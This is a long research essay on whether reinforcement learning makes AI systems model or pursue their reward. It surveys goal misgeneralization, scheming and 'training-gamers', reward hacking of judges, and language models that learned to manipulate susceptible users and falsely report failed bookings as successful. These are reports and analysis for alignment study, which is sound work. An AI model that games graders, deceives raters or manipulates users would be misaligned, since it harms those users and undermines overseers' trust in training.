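The agent still collected many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

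Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic. Across 950 images, it predicted much more reward near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Both had done well in training without learning the actual rule.

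In another of their games, the agent got a reward for opening chests, which required keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

These results strongly support one part of Turner's view. An agent can get high reward throughout training and end up with a target that is neither the reward nor what reliably brings it. But they don't show that the agent lacks a representation of reward, because an agent that wanted reward and mistakenly believed that it came from reaching the right-hand end would also run past the coin. Even if the CoinRun agent was like this, it wouldn't have known to look elsewhere when no reward arrived, because it had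 no memory and didn't receive its reward as an input.

The experiments by Langosco and colleagues also don't show that the agent plans towards a goal. The researchers say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network runs an optimization process of its own. They define goal-directedness by behaviour, comparing how well two hypotheses predict an agent's movements. One is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other is that it is following a table of responses. In a gridworld, they constructed a set of paths that always led to the goal's old position. Their method gave these paths a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. But the table in the second hypothesis could respond only to the type of square in front of the agent. A table with an entry for every position could have produced the same paths.

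When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents ignored it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that such failures generally arise because a policy with the wrong goal is close to optimal when training rarely includes situations that distinguish that goal from the right one.

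### Does higher reward favour tracking reward?

Critics of Turner's essay point out that training algorithms search for policies with higher reward. If a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to score highly will score better than doing the task as intended wherever the two differ. In the office with reliable stamps, for example, following the stamps raises a chatbot's average score from 0.7 to 0.95. The critics argue that this is a reason to expect training to find the policy that tracks reward.

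Turner replies that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Turner also compares training with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things. So training can select for reward without producing an agent that pursues it.

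Turner is right about the logic, but the critics need only a weaker claim, that higher reward makes a policy more likely to emerge. CoinRun offers some support for this. If a policy that ignores the coin still hits it in 55% of levels where the coin is placed randomly, and those levels make up 2% of training, the policy loses 0.9% of the available reward. This small loss seems to have been enough to push many agents towards the coin.

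But the coin is part of the task, and nothing in CoinRun gave an agent extra reward for tracking the program that counts the points. Where high scores from the grader don't match success at the task, as in the stamped office, the critics have a good argument that training will favour behaviour fitted to the grader. This doesn't establish that the system represents the grader, since two rules about colours are enough to average 0.95. That conclusion is more plausible when graders differ in too many ways for separate rules to cover, which is the main argument of those who think varied training favours a model of the grader.

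### Exploration and convergence

Training may also fail to find a higher-scoring policy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the policy gradient is only a local direction and does not guarantee a globally optimal policy. For example, the chatbot could raise its average score from 0.7 to 0.8 by telling a joke that makes the rater lenient and then using flattery. If it does this on average once in a million responses, there is a 99% chance that it will not do it in its first 10,000. Until it does, the joke receives no score, so training cannot reinforce it.

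Some theorems do guarantee that an algorithm will find an optimal policy. Turner discusses value iteration, which estimates the value of every state and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states. A large reward in a distant state gradually raises the estimates of all states that lead to it. Turner argues that if this process applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make everyone travel there to take it.

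Learning algorithms that work from experience generally need to try every action in every state repeatedly for such a guarantee to hold. Turner objects that a real agent could not do this, because trying everything even once would soon destroy it. An agent might therefore never discover what happens when it tampers with its reward.

Lack of exploration is a good reply to the claim that a theorem guarantees trained agents will seize control of their reward. It is less reassuring about ordinary flaws in grading. A chatbot can discover that raters like compliments or overlook errors in long proofs without exploring anything unusual, because many normal responses will reveal it. Lack of exploration is a better reason to doubt that training will teach a system to overwrite a file it has never opened.

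Even where these theorems apply, they guarantee only that the agent behaves optimally. An agent could do that by looking up good actions in a table, so the theorems don't imply that it represents reward.

### Networks that receive reward as an input

Meta-learning provides a more direct objection. In meta-learning, training on many related tasks produces a network that can adapt to a new task without further changes to its weights. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, gave a network a memory and, at each step, supplied it with its previous action and the amount of reward that followed.

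In their first experiment, the network repeatedly chose between two levers, or "arms". Each arm gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing. The researchers drew both probabilities at random for each episode of 100 choices, so the better arm was unpredictable at the start of each episode. After 20,000 episodes of training, they froze the weights and tested the network on new pairs of arms.

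The frozen network still learned which arm to prefer. Its average performance across the five best of 100 training settings beat Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for this problem, but not the optimal method. When the researchers removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

In this task, each arm's probability of reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a policy that ignores past rewards averages 0.5 per choice. A player who always knew the better arm would average two thirds. To average more than 0.5, the network must let past rewards affect its later choices.

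*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar method. A slow algorithm trains the network's weights, and the network's changing activity then carries out a second, faster learning algorithm. A policy-gradient method can therefore produce a network that itself learns from reward, so knowing which algorithm trained a system is not enough to infer what the system does with reward.

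A look-up table could still play the two-armed game, but it would need a row for every possible history of choices and rewards, which means about $4\times10^{59}$ rows for the last choice alone. A network of 48 units, like the one Wang and colleagues used, must compress these histories, and the obvious way to do that is to estimate how much reward each arm gives.

The meta-learning objection therefore refutes the claim that reward never has to be represented. If the reward rule varies between tasks and past rewards are the only clue to it, a competent agent must keep track of something about reward. But this is only reward prediction. The network has to represent which arm gives more reward, but not the computer that draws the random numbers or the fact that it is in training. The experiment also can't show whether the network pursues reward for its own sake, because the game has no task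 apart from getting reward.

How far the objection applies to a language model depends on what feedback the model receives. A chatbot that writes one response and never receives its score is like the network without a reward input. A coding agent that can run the tests that determine its score receives something very close to its reward while it works.

### When reward could become the target

Turner allows that reward could become an agent's target. According to the essay, this could happen most directly if the agent already makes decisions because it expects reward. For example, if someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, learning can strengthen that way of deciding. Turner also says that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward across many tasks, that the choice of algorithm might matter, and that starting from a pretrained language model would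 make a difference that the essay does not analyse.

In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner gives up one of the original arguments, that an agent would acquire other goals before it had any concept of reward, so thoughts about reward would come too late to become its main motive. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen such thoughts from the start. Turner now considers it more likely than in 2022 that a system will pursue reward directly, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one that does so spontaneously.

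The later essay also distinguishes pursuing the reward signal from finding unintended solutions to a task, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. Turner says nearly all observed cases are of the second kind. Commenters disagree about how much this distinction matters. One argues that the two kinds of system would behave alike except in unusual situations, such as when a system has a chance to overwrite the reward value in the computer's memory. Another replies that if developers were confident that a system was pursuing reward, they would change their plans substantially, because they would have to concentrate on securing the reward function.

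Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" concerns those same unusual situations. It is an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Turner notes that such an agent need not represent reward. A look-up table could qualify if it listed "press the button" for every situation where the button was within reach.

The robot that collects trash could be the opposite case. Suppose it learns that the button changes its weights and that people press it to train the robot. The robot then has situational awareness and a model of its reward process. But if training has strengthened only its tendencies to deal with trash, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button. It might even avoid the button because it predicts that a press would make it less interested in trash. It would then be using its model of the reward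 process to resist reward, much as the TI-considering agent avoided the user who would have corrected it.

On this view, reinforcement learning need not make an agent represent its reward, and an agent that does represent its reward need not want it. A particular agent may still represent its reward and want it.

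## The view that varied training favours modelling the reward process without requiring it

The variety of training may affect how likely it is to produce an agent that represents its reward. A system that only writes code for one test suite can learn that suite's quirks as habits, but it needs more habits for each new kind of grader. People who hold the fourth view therefore think varied training favours a general practice of working out what the grader rewards, even though habits alone could in principle do equally well.

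### Why awareness of training might pay

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that trains a single network, called Alex, on tasks as different as programming, novel-writing and forecasting, with much of the reward coming from human evaluators. Memorized responses would not cover so many tasks, so Cotra expects Alex to acquire a broad understanding of the world, including its own training. Alex would be like a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays. Whenever the evaluators were wrong about something, Alex would score better by telling them what they believed than by telling them the truth. Cotra calls using this understanding to look as good as possible "playing the training game". Straightforward honesty could never earn more reward than this, and could earn as much only if Alex never recognized an opportunity to gain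 by deceit.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that a system would do better at many ordinary tasks if it had information about itself. A chatbot that knew which subjects it got wrong could express the right amount of confidence, and one that understood what people usually want from AI systems could follow requests better. The same understanding would let a system reason about flaws in its feedback. It could then behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flaw only where it predicted its supervisors would not notice.

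*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) uses "training-gamers" for systems that understand their training and aim for reward in the current episode. Carlsmith distinguishes general information about the world, including how machine learning works, from self-locating information, such as the fact that developers are training this system on this reward. Some advanced systems would probably acquire both unless developers worked to prevent it. A robot butler, for instance, would need to know where its body was, what time it was and which jobs it could do. But Carlsmith thinks that coding, and perhaps some research, may not require this situational awareness.

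Much of this useful information isn't about the reward process. A robot butler can know where its arms are, and a chatbot can know that it is bad at chemistry, without knowing anything about who scores their work. Habits can also sometimes replace information about graders. For example, a system that always agreed with its evaluators' politics would do as well as Alex on their political questions.

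### What a language model has already read

Developers usually begin by pretraining a language model to predict enormous amounts of text. The text includes a great deal about machine learning, and presumably about how people mark exams and rate products. Reinforcement learning therefore only has to make information already in the network affect its answers, rather than build a model of graders from scores alone. In the talk *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra adds that training by prediction also favours a model that understands its training process, since this understanding could sometimes improve its predictions.

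This weakens the earlier argument about exploration. A chatbot that had read that people give higher marks when amused might tell the joke once in a hundred responses instead of once in a million. Training would then have about 100 jokes to reinforce in 10,000 responses. The *Out of context tutorial* on Owain Evans's website describes a more extreme possibility, in which a model that had learned during pretraining how its tests work could exploit a flaw the first time it met one, without trial and error.

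The tutorial illustrates the mechanism with an invented chatbot called Pangolin. Suppose a model has read that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. A prompt that mentions Latent AI's chatbot but not German could then lead the model to reply in German. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which language models changed their outputs to match descriptions of AI systems in their training data, although the descriptions contained no example outputs.

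It is less clear that pretraining supplies self-locating information. Carlsmith imagines a document containing the sentence "you are a language model being trained at OpenAI". Models at other companies may train on the same document, so no model can conclude from the sentence alone that it is true. Later training teaches chatbots to give their own names, but a chatbot could learn this merely as the right reply to a certain question. Ngo and colleagues found that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its architecture and training. This is good evidence that the model contained the information, but not that the information affected its answers to other questions. Carlsmith would still assume by default that a system understood such facts if it applied them coherently across many situations.

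### Different motivations with the same reward

Even a system with all this information might not pursue reward. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris try to predict which "cognitive patterns" training will strengthen. A cognitive pattern is a computation in the network that affects the system's actions, and it gains influence if those actions cause training to strengthen it. A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours whichever actions it predicts will bring about a particular outcome.

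Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, their causal graph is

$$\text{actions}\to\begin{Bmatrix}\text{tests passed}\\ \text{reward-model score}\end{Bmatrix}\to\text{reward}\to\begin{matrix}\text{influence after}\\ \text{deployment}\end{matrix}\to\begin{matrix}\text{later}\\ \text{consequences}\end{matrix}$$

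To estimate how strongly training favours a motivation, one works out what an agent with that motivation would do and follows the arrows to "influence after deployment". The more the agent's actions increase that influence, the "fitter" the motivation is.

Suppose there are ten tests worth one point each, one of which requires a wrong answer, and a reward model that gives up to 5 more points. An agent that writes correct code and describes it honestly might pass nine tests and get 4 points from the reward model, for a total of 13 out of 15. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could lead an agent to score all 15. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else close to the cause of their own influence. Schemers want something that their influence would later help to bring about, such as a world full of paperclips. A "kludge" is a mixture of narrower motivations, such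 as passing every test, including the wrong one, and writing the kind of comments that the reward model scores highly.

An agent of each kind would need different information:

| Motivation | What the agent pursues | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward in the current episode | How the tests and the reward model will score its work |
| Influence-seeking | Its own influence after deployment | The scores, and how training and the developers will respond to its behaviour |
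| Scheming | A later goal | All of the above, and how its influence would serve the goal |
| Kludge | Several narrow aims | Only whether its actions achieve those aims |

All four can earn 15, so reward alone does not determine which of them emerges. The kludge needs no model of the reward process beyond what its narrow aims involve. A look-up table of good actions is the extreme case of such a kludge.

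Training strengthens certain motivations that sound close to reward, but only in some circumstances. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where developers record rewards. If the only way to raise the number is to pass more tests, training strengthens this motivation. But if the agent can edit the log file without changing the reward that the learning algorithm uses, editing it does not strengthen the motivation.

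Mallen and Shlegeris attribute motivations to a system to predict its behaviour, and do not claim that the network contains any part corresponding to a motivation or a belief. If training selected a reward-seeker in this sense, a researcher would still have to find out whether it represented reward internally.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to reward-seeking compared with similar motivations. For example, an agent could want a high return for each action instead of a high reward for the whole episode. When training gives a single reward at the end of each episode, as is standard for language models, the two motivations lead to the same behaviour. The essay adds that an agent can seek return without explicitly reasoning about it before every action, because it can reuse the results of earlier reasoning. Even a fitness-seeker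 may therefore rely mostly on habits.

Influence-seeking can differ from reward-seeking because developers also decide which systems to deploy. For example, they might truthfully offer an agent control over its own reward in an isolated test. An agent that wanted reward in the current episode should accept, even if the developers then retrained it, while an influence-seeking agent should decline. If developers kept only agents that declined, they could end up favouring agents that model more of the reward process, including the developers themselves.

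### Why variety might favour general motivations

Since several motivations are equally fit, Mallen and Shlegeris consider what they call implicit priors, which are anything besides reward that makes training more likely to produce one motivation than another. One general motivation may use fewer of a network's parameters than many narrow ones, but a narrow habit can produce an answer faster than reasoning about what the grader will reward. Pretraining also matters because it makes some kinds of reasoning common before reinforcement learning begins.

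Mallen and Shlegeris's main argument for general motivations is that they can help with each new kind of training task. Suppose the coding agent starts receiving tasks from a different company, whose tests reward short programs. It has no habit of writing short programs, but it can work out from the task description that they would score well. If reasoning about the score leads it to write one, training strengthens that reasoning. The same thing can happen with each later new task. Each narrow habit is useful only on its own kind of task, so training strengthens it less often. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with the way language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorizing every text.

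The argument depends on variety in the rewards as well as the tasks. As Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge, developers might use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one motivation for each could be enough. A thousand coding tasks with the same kind of tests may provide less variety in rewards than ten tasks whose graders reward different things.

### A toy model of varied training

Meinke, in *Physics of RL* (2026), turns this argument into a mathematical model. It sorts a system's responses in each training environment into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If $p$ is the probability of a reward-seeking response, the expected reward is

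$$R=p\,s+(1-p)\,\ell,$$

where $s$ is the reward-seeking skill, the average reward when the system reasons about reward, and $\ell$ is the local skill, the average reward when it doesn't.

Each of the three quantities is an S-shaped function, running from 0 to 1, of its own parameter. Call the parameters $x$ for $p$, $y$ for $s$ and $z$ for $\ell$. If training moves them in the direction that increases $R$ fastest, their rates of change in a single environment are

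$$\dot x=\alpha_x\,p(1-p)(s-\ell),\qquad \dot y=\alpha_y\,p\,s(1-s),\qquad \dot z=\alpha_z\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell).$$

The "learnabilities" $\alpha_x$, $\alpha_y$ and $\alpha_z$ set how quickly each parameter responds to training. Reward-seeking becomes more likely when $s$ is above $\ell$. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the system uses it.

Suppose all three learnabilities are 1, and reward-seeking starts with a probability of 0.01, a skill of 0.6 and a local skill of 0.3. The initial rates are

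$$\dot x=0.01\times0.99\times0.3\approx0.003,\qquad \dot z=0.99\times0.3\times0.7\approx0.21.$$

The parameter for local skill therefore changes about 70 times as fast as the one for the probability of reward-seeking. The reward-seeking skill hardly improves, because the system so rarely uses it. By the time local skill reaches the same level, about 0.6, the probability of reward-seeking has risen only from 1% to about 1.01%. After that it falls, because responses that ignore reward now score better. So even a strategy that starts by earning twice as much can lose if the system rarely tries it.

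Transfer between environments can reverse this result. Suppose there are $N$ environments with the same starting values, and whatever makes reward-seeking more likely in one makes it equally more likely in all the others, but skills don't transfer. The rate $\dot x$ is then $N$ times as large, while $\dot z$ stays the same. With 70 environments, the two parameters initially change at the same rate, but local skill still catches up before reward-seeking becomes common. With these numbers, reward-seeking comes to dominate at about 120 environments. If it had started with a probability of 0.1%, it would have needed about 1,200.

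Meinke uses "critical diversity" for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher the critical diversity, and Meinke's log-log plots of the two are roughly straight lines. The pattern also appeared in simulations where environments differed and similar environments shared more of what the system learned. In those simulations, reward-seeking gave higher reward on average than local skill and transferred at least as well.

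In a single environment, reward-seeking can also win without an initial advantage if its skill improves much faster. A commenter suggests that it might, because an agent that reasons explicitly about reward may be more likely to try effective strategies and to apply what it learns in one setting to another. The commenter adds that narrower motivations might instead make the best strategies easier to find.

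The model relies on several unrealistic assumptions:

- every response either is or is not reward-seeking, and reward-seeking is a single tendency;
- getting better at the task without thinking about reward doesn't make the system better at it when it does think about reward, or the other way round;
- the effects of transfer from different environments simply add up;
- both kinds of response can eventually earn the maximum reward;
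- the system trains on all environments at once instead of moving from easy to hard ones.

Meinke thinks the last assumption makes little qualitative difference, and that letting local skill help the reward-seeking skill would make reward-seeking more likely to win. The essay presents the model as a source of hypotheses and proposes testing it by measuring skills and transfer in small language models. Researchers' observations of real systems reasoning about reward partly prompted the essay, but those observations don't establish that varied training caused the reasoning.

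Meinke also defines reward-seeking broadly, writing in a reply to a comment that it could mean thinking about what the grader wants, what will update the system's weights, or what number a computer has stored in a particular place in memory. A system could think about what the grader wants with a model of the grader and no situational awareness. So even if the toy model were accurate, it would not show which sense of modelling varied training favours.

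### The cost of thinking about the grader

One commenter on Meinke's essay objects that reasoning about what the grader will reward leaves a system less room in its response for the task, and that developers may penalize long responses. Meinke's model does not include such penalties.

The effect of a penalty on reward-seeking depends on the stage of training. Suppose the penalty lowers the reward for every reward-seeking response by 0.05. At the start of the example, reward-seeking would still earn 0.55, against 0.3 for responses that ignore reward. Late in training, if both skills had reached their maximum, reward-seeking would earn 0.95 against 1, and further training would gradually remove it. But local skill may never reach its maximum. If reward-seeking becomes dominant while local skill is at 0.55, responses that ignore reward become too rare to improve quickly, and reward-seeking keeps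 its lead despite the penalty.

Reusing earlier conclusions could also reduce how much a system has to reason about its reward process. A system might work out once that a certain company's tests reward short programs, then write short programs for that company without thinking about it again. The longer it did this, the harder it would be to tell from its behaviour on that company's tasks whether it still had a model of the grader. Only a change in the tests would distinguish it from a system that had learned the habit directly.

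Scheming is likely to require more reasoning than reward-seeking, since a schemer also has to work out how reward serves its later goals. Carlsmith suggests that developers could deliberately make this extra reasoning a greater disadvantage, for instance by putting systems under time pressure. Time pressure might work against schemers, but it would also favour quick habits over any explicit reasoning about graders.

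### Other skills that transfer

Another objection is that reward-seeking is not the only skill that transfers between environments. A commenter gives the example of arithmetic. Reading instructions carefully and checking one's work are also useful almost everywhere, and none of these skills involves thinking about reward. In Meinke's model, they all count as "local" skill even though they apply widely.

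If local skill transferred as well as reward-seeking and its skill, then $\dot x$, $\dot y$ and $\dot z$ would all grow by the same factor in the version with identical environments. Training would go faster but end in the same place, so the number of environments would not affect the outcome. The argument from variety therefore works only if reward-seeking transfers better than the general skills that compete with it, or has some other advantage.

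Modelling the graders could give a system an advantage where they reward something other than good work. General competence can take the coding agent to 13 points on every set of tasks. The other 2 points depend on noticing that a test is wrong or that the reward model likes a certain kind of comment. Skill at arithmetic doesn't help the agent notice these flaws, and if every set of tasks has different flaws, neither does a habit learned on one set. If the flaws are similar everywhere, a habit is enough. For example, a system whose graders all prefer confident answers can learn to sound confident. So varied training favours modelling the graders mainly when they depart from the intended task in varied ways and the system can find out what those departures are.

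### Where training starts

Reinforcement learning can also amplify differences that existed before training. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a system that chooses randomly among several fixed policies. They prove that training eventually reduces the probability of choosing any policy that earns less than the maximum reward to zero. If several policies earn the maximum, whichever starts out more likely becomes steadily more likely relative to the others.

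In the models in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), the size of each update depends on how much better than average a policy does and on how often the system uses it. So if two policies are equally good, the more common one gets the larger update.

Suppose a system starts out failing a task 60% of the time, completing it to help the user 30% of the time, and completing it to get reward 10% of the time. Both motivations earn the same reward. When training has cut the failure rate to 1%, the system acts to help the user about 95% of the time and to get reward about 4% of the time. The ratio between the two has risen from 3:1 to about 24:1 despite the equal reward. If their starting probabilities had been swapped, the system would instead act to get reward about 95% of the time.

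A strategy that is rare at first can still become dominant if it earns a higher reward and training lasts long enough. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average, and a way of cheating always earns 1. If cheating is rare at first, the system learns to make honest attempts and only later shifts to cheating. Real training uses limited samples of behaviour, so chance can also determine which strategy gets established. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar possibility, in which an agent gets caught trying a trick early in training and never tries a subtler version that would have been rewarded. These models cover only one task, so they don't show how much variety would weaken the influence of the starting point.

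Barzdukas and colleagues also ran experiments with small language models. They first taught a model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. When the researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, it began answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

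In an extension with six labels, the researchers built a model that could learn to answer questions under any three of them and refuse the rest. Training on three labels at once, rather than just one, taught it to recognize which three it was training on. The researchers deliberately built in this possibility, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has such an effect. But it does show that more varied training need not produce one general motivation, because a system can instead learn more precisely which tasks belong to its training.

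## Can a system exploit its raters without knowing it is being trained?

The chatbot that made strict raters lenient by opening with a joke was an invented example, and a table of four averages was enough to explain its behavior. Researchers have also trained real systems in settings where influencing or misleading a scorer raises the score. Some of these systems were far too simple to represent a person. Others were language models already trained on a great deal of text about people and grading, so it is harder to tell whether they used that knowledge.

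### Learners with no concept of a user

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning its users' tastes, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. If training rewards only the accuracy of the present prediction, it seems to give the recommender no incentive to drive users away, because doing so would improve only later predictions. Krueger and colleagues asked whether this would still hold if developers added a second layer of training around the first.

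Their second layer was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

The simplest reinforcement-learning test in "Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. However, an agent that considers only the present reward should defect. Ordinary training on the present reward almost always led to defection. With population-based training, large populations often learned to cooperate, because agents that had been cooperating tended to have higher rewards when the procedure compared them.

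Each agent's policy in this test was a single number that set its probability of defecting. That number can't represent a user, a rater or a training process, and it doesn't predict reward. So a system can learn to influence its future rewards without modelling the reward process in any of the three senses.

A second layer of training isn't always necessary. In three of five runs, an agent that used Q-learning and ignored future rewards kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It seldom changed its action, so most of the times it cooperated, it had also cooperated just before. As a result, its reward predictions overestimated how much reward cooperating brought.

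Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender was a small network that learned to predict clicks. When the recommender put an article at the top for one type of user, that type became more interested in the article's topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made predictions improve faster, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%.

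Some change was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the simulation, but selection increased it. The recommender had to predict which articles each type of user would click on, but it didn't have to represent how articles change people.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the learners among several copies of the environment, so the benefit of changing a copy went to a different learner. The method worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

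### Which flaw a model finds first

A language model might exploit a judge because it has information about what such judges overlook. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simpler explanation. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model deciding which answers were correct. Some of the judges wrongly accepted certain kinds of answer that contained no mathematics. Training can reinforce such an answer only if the model happens to write it and the judge accepts it, so the number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step should be about

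$$N\times p\times f,$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step (256 in these experiments), $p$ is the proportion of responses of that kind, and $f$ is how often the judge accepts them. Lyu and colleagues call this product the exposure and measured it before training.

The model rarely wrote such answers on its own, and it exploited nothing in 300 steps of ordinary training. The researchers therefore planted 14 kinds of bad answer in its earlier training data at different rates. The model came to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs. It was the kind the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the kind the model initially wrote most often in only two.

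In six further runs, the researchers planted only two kinds, and exposure again identified the winner every time. One judge accepted the losing kind 90% of the time and the winning kind only 61%, but the model initially wrote the winning kind several times as often.

These models began with whatever had brought them the most reward by chance. This is strong evidence for trial and error, because a model with good information about its judge would have a reason to begin with whatever the judge accepts most readily. Exploitation also began about twice as early when exposure was twice as high, as expected if training needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded examples.

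Models sometimes switched later to a kind of answer that the judge accepted more often. The training algorithm can explain this without the models gaining insight into the judge. It compares each response with others to the same problem, so once most of them use the same trick, only a kind of answer that the judge accepts more often does better than average. All these results come from one small model and bad answers that the researchers had planted, so they don't show how a larger model would find a flaw.

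Training can also produce habits that are specific to a judge. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted how often models ended an answer by summarizing or assessing their own work. Before training, the model did so in 10 of 541 answers. After training with one judge, it did so in 133, and after training with each of the others, in 15 to 23. In 56 of the 133, it said that it had followed the instructions, although it failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters. The model had clearly adapted to its judge, but a habit of ending answers in a certain way would be enough to produce these numbers.

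### Susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users asked for emotional support, political opinions, help with bookings or advice about risky choices. When all the users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement or false reassurance, the model learned to provide it within a few rounds of training.

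The researchers then made only some users in the emotional support conversations susceptible. Background information at the start of each conversation implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else appropriately. The result also held when the background didn't describe susceptible users as gullible.

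To do this, the model had to respond to a difference between people who give different ratings. It therefore modeled the reward process in the minimal sense of encoding a variable inside it, much like the stamps that distinguished strict raters from lenient ones. The model didn't need to predict how its advice would change anyone, since each of these conversations consisted of one exchange. It didn't need situational awareness either.

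Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and it was often willing to manipulate people for their supposed benefit. It seemed able to give the correct reasons for treating susceptible users differently, although no one had trained it to explain this. This is some evidence that it represented susceptible users as people with certain traits and not just as a pattern of words. But the researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers.

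In the booking conversations, the model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model learned to discourage people from booking instead. It could learn this without any information about the filter, because the filter determined which conversations training could reinforce. The result therefore doesn't show that the model knew about the filter, even though it looks as if the model had found a way around it.

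### When the model can't tell users apart

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit annotators only in ways that work on average. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to comfort people, using each user's emotional state at the end of the conversation as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the proportion of these validation-seekers from zero to half.

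They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged half of the writers to be at fault. The researchers measured how often the model endorsed a writer, which meant saying the writer was not in the wrong and not mentioning any fault of theirs.

Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the writers who were at fault, and training without validation-seekers barely changed this rate. Each ten-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points. Asking for honesty made little difference. The endorsement rate rose by 11 points among writers who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who did not.

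To find out whether the model had become worse at recognizing fault or just readier to endorse people, Zhang and colleagues used two standard measures:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big].$$

$H$ is the proportion of writers not at fault whom the model endorses, $F$ is the same proportion for writers at fault, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A higher $d'$ means the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means it endorses writers more readily.

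Before training, $H$ was 0.61 and $F$ was 0.34, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.69 and a $c$ of about 0.07. Across runs, the trend is that raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowers $c$ by 0.46 and raises $d'$ by 0.12. With those changes, the model would endorse about 79% of writers who were not at fault and 50% of those who were. It would distinguish the two groups slightly better than before but use a lower threshold for endorsing either.

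The results changed when the researchers told the model each user's goal during training. The model then endorsed at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. When people at fault had other goals, the model endorsed them less often than it had before training.

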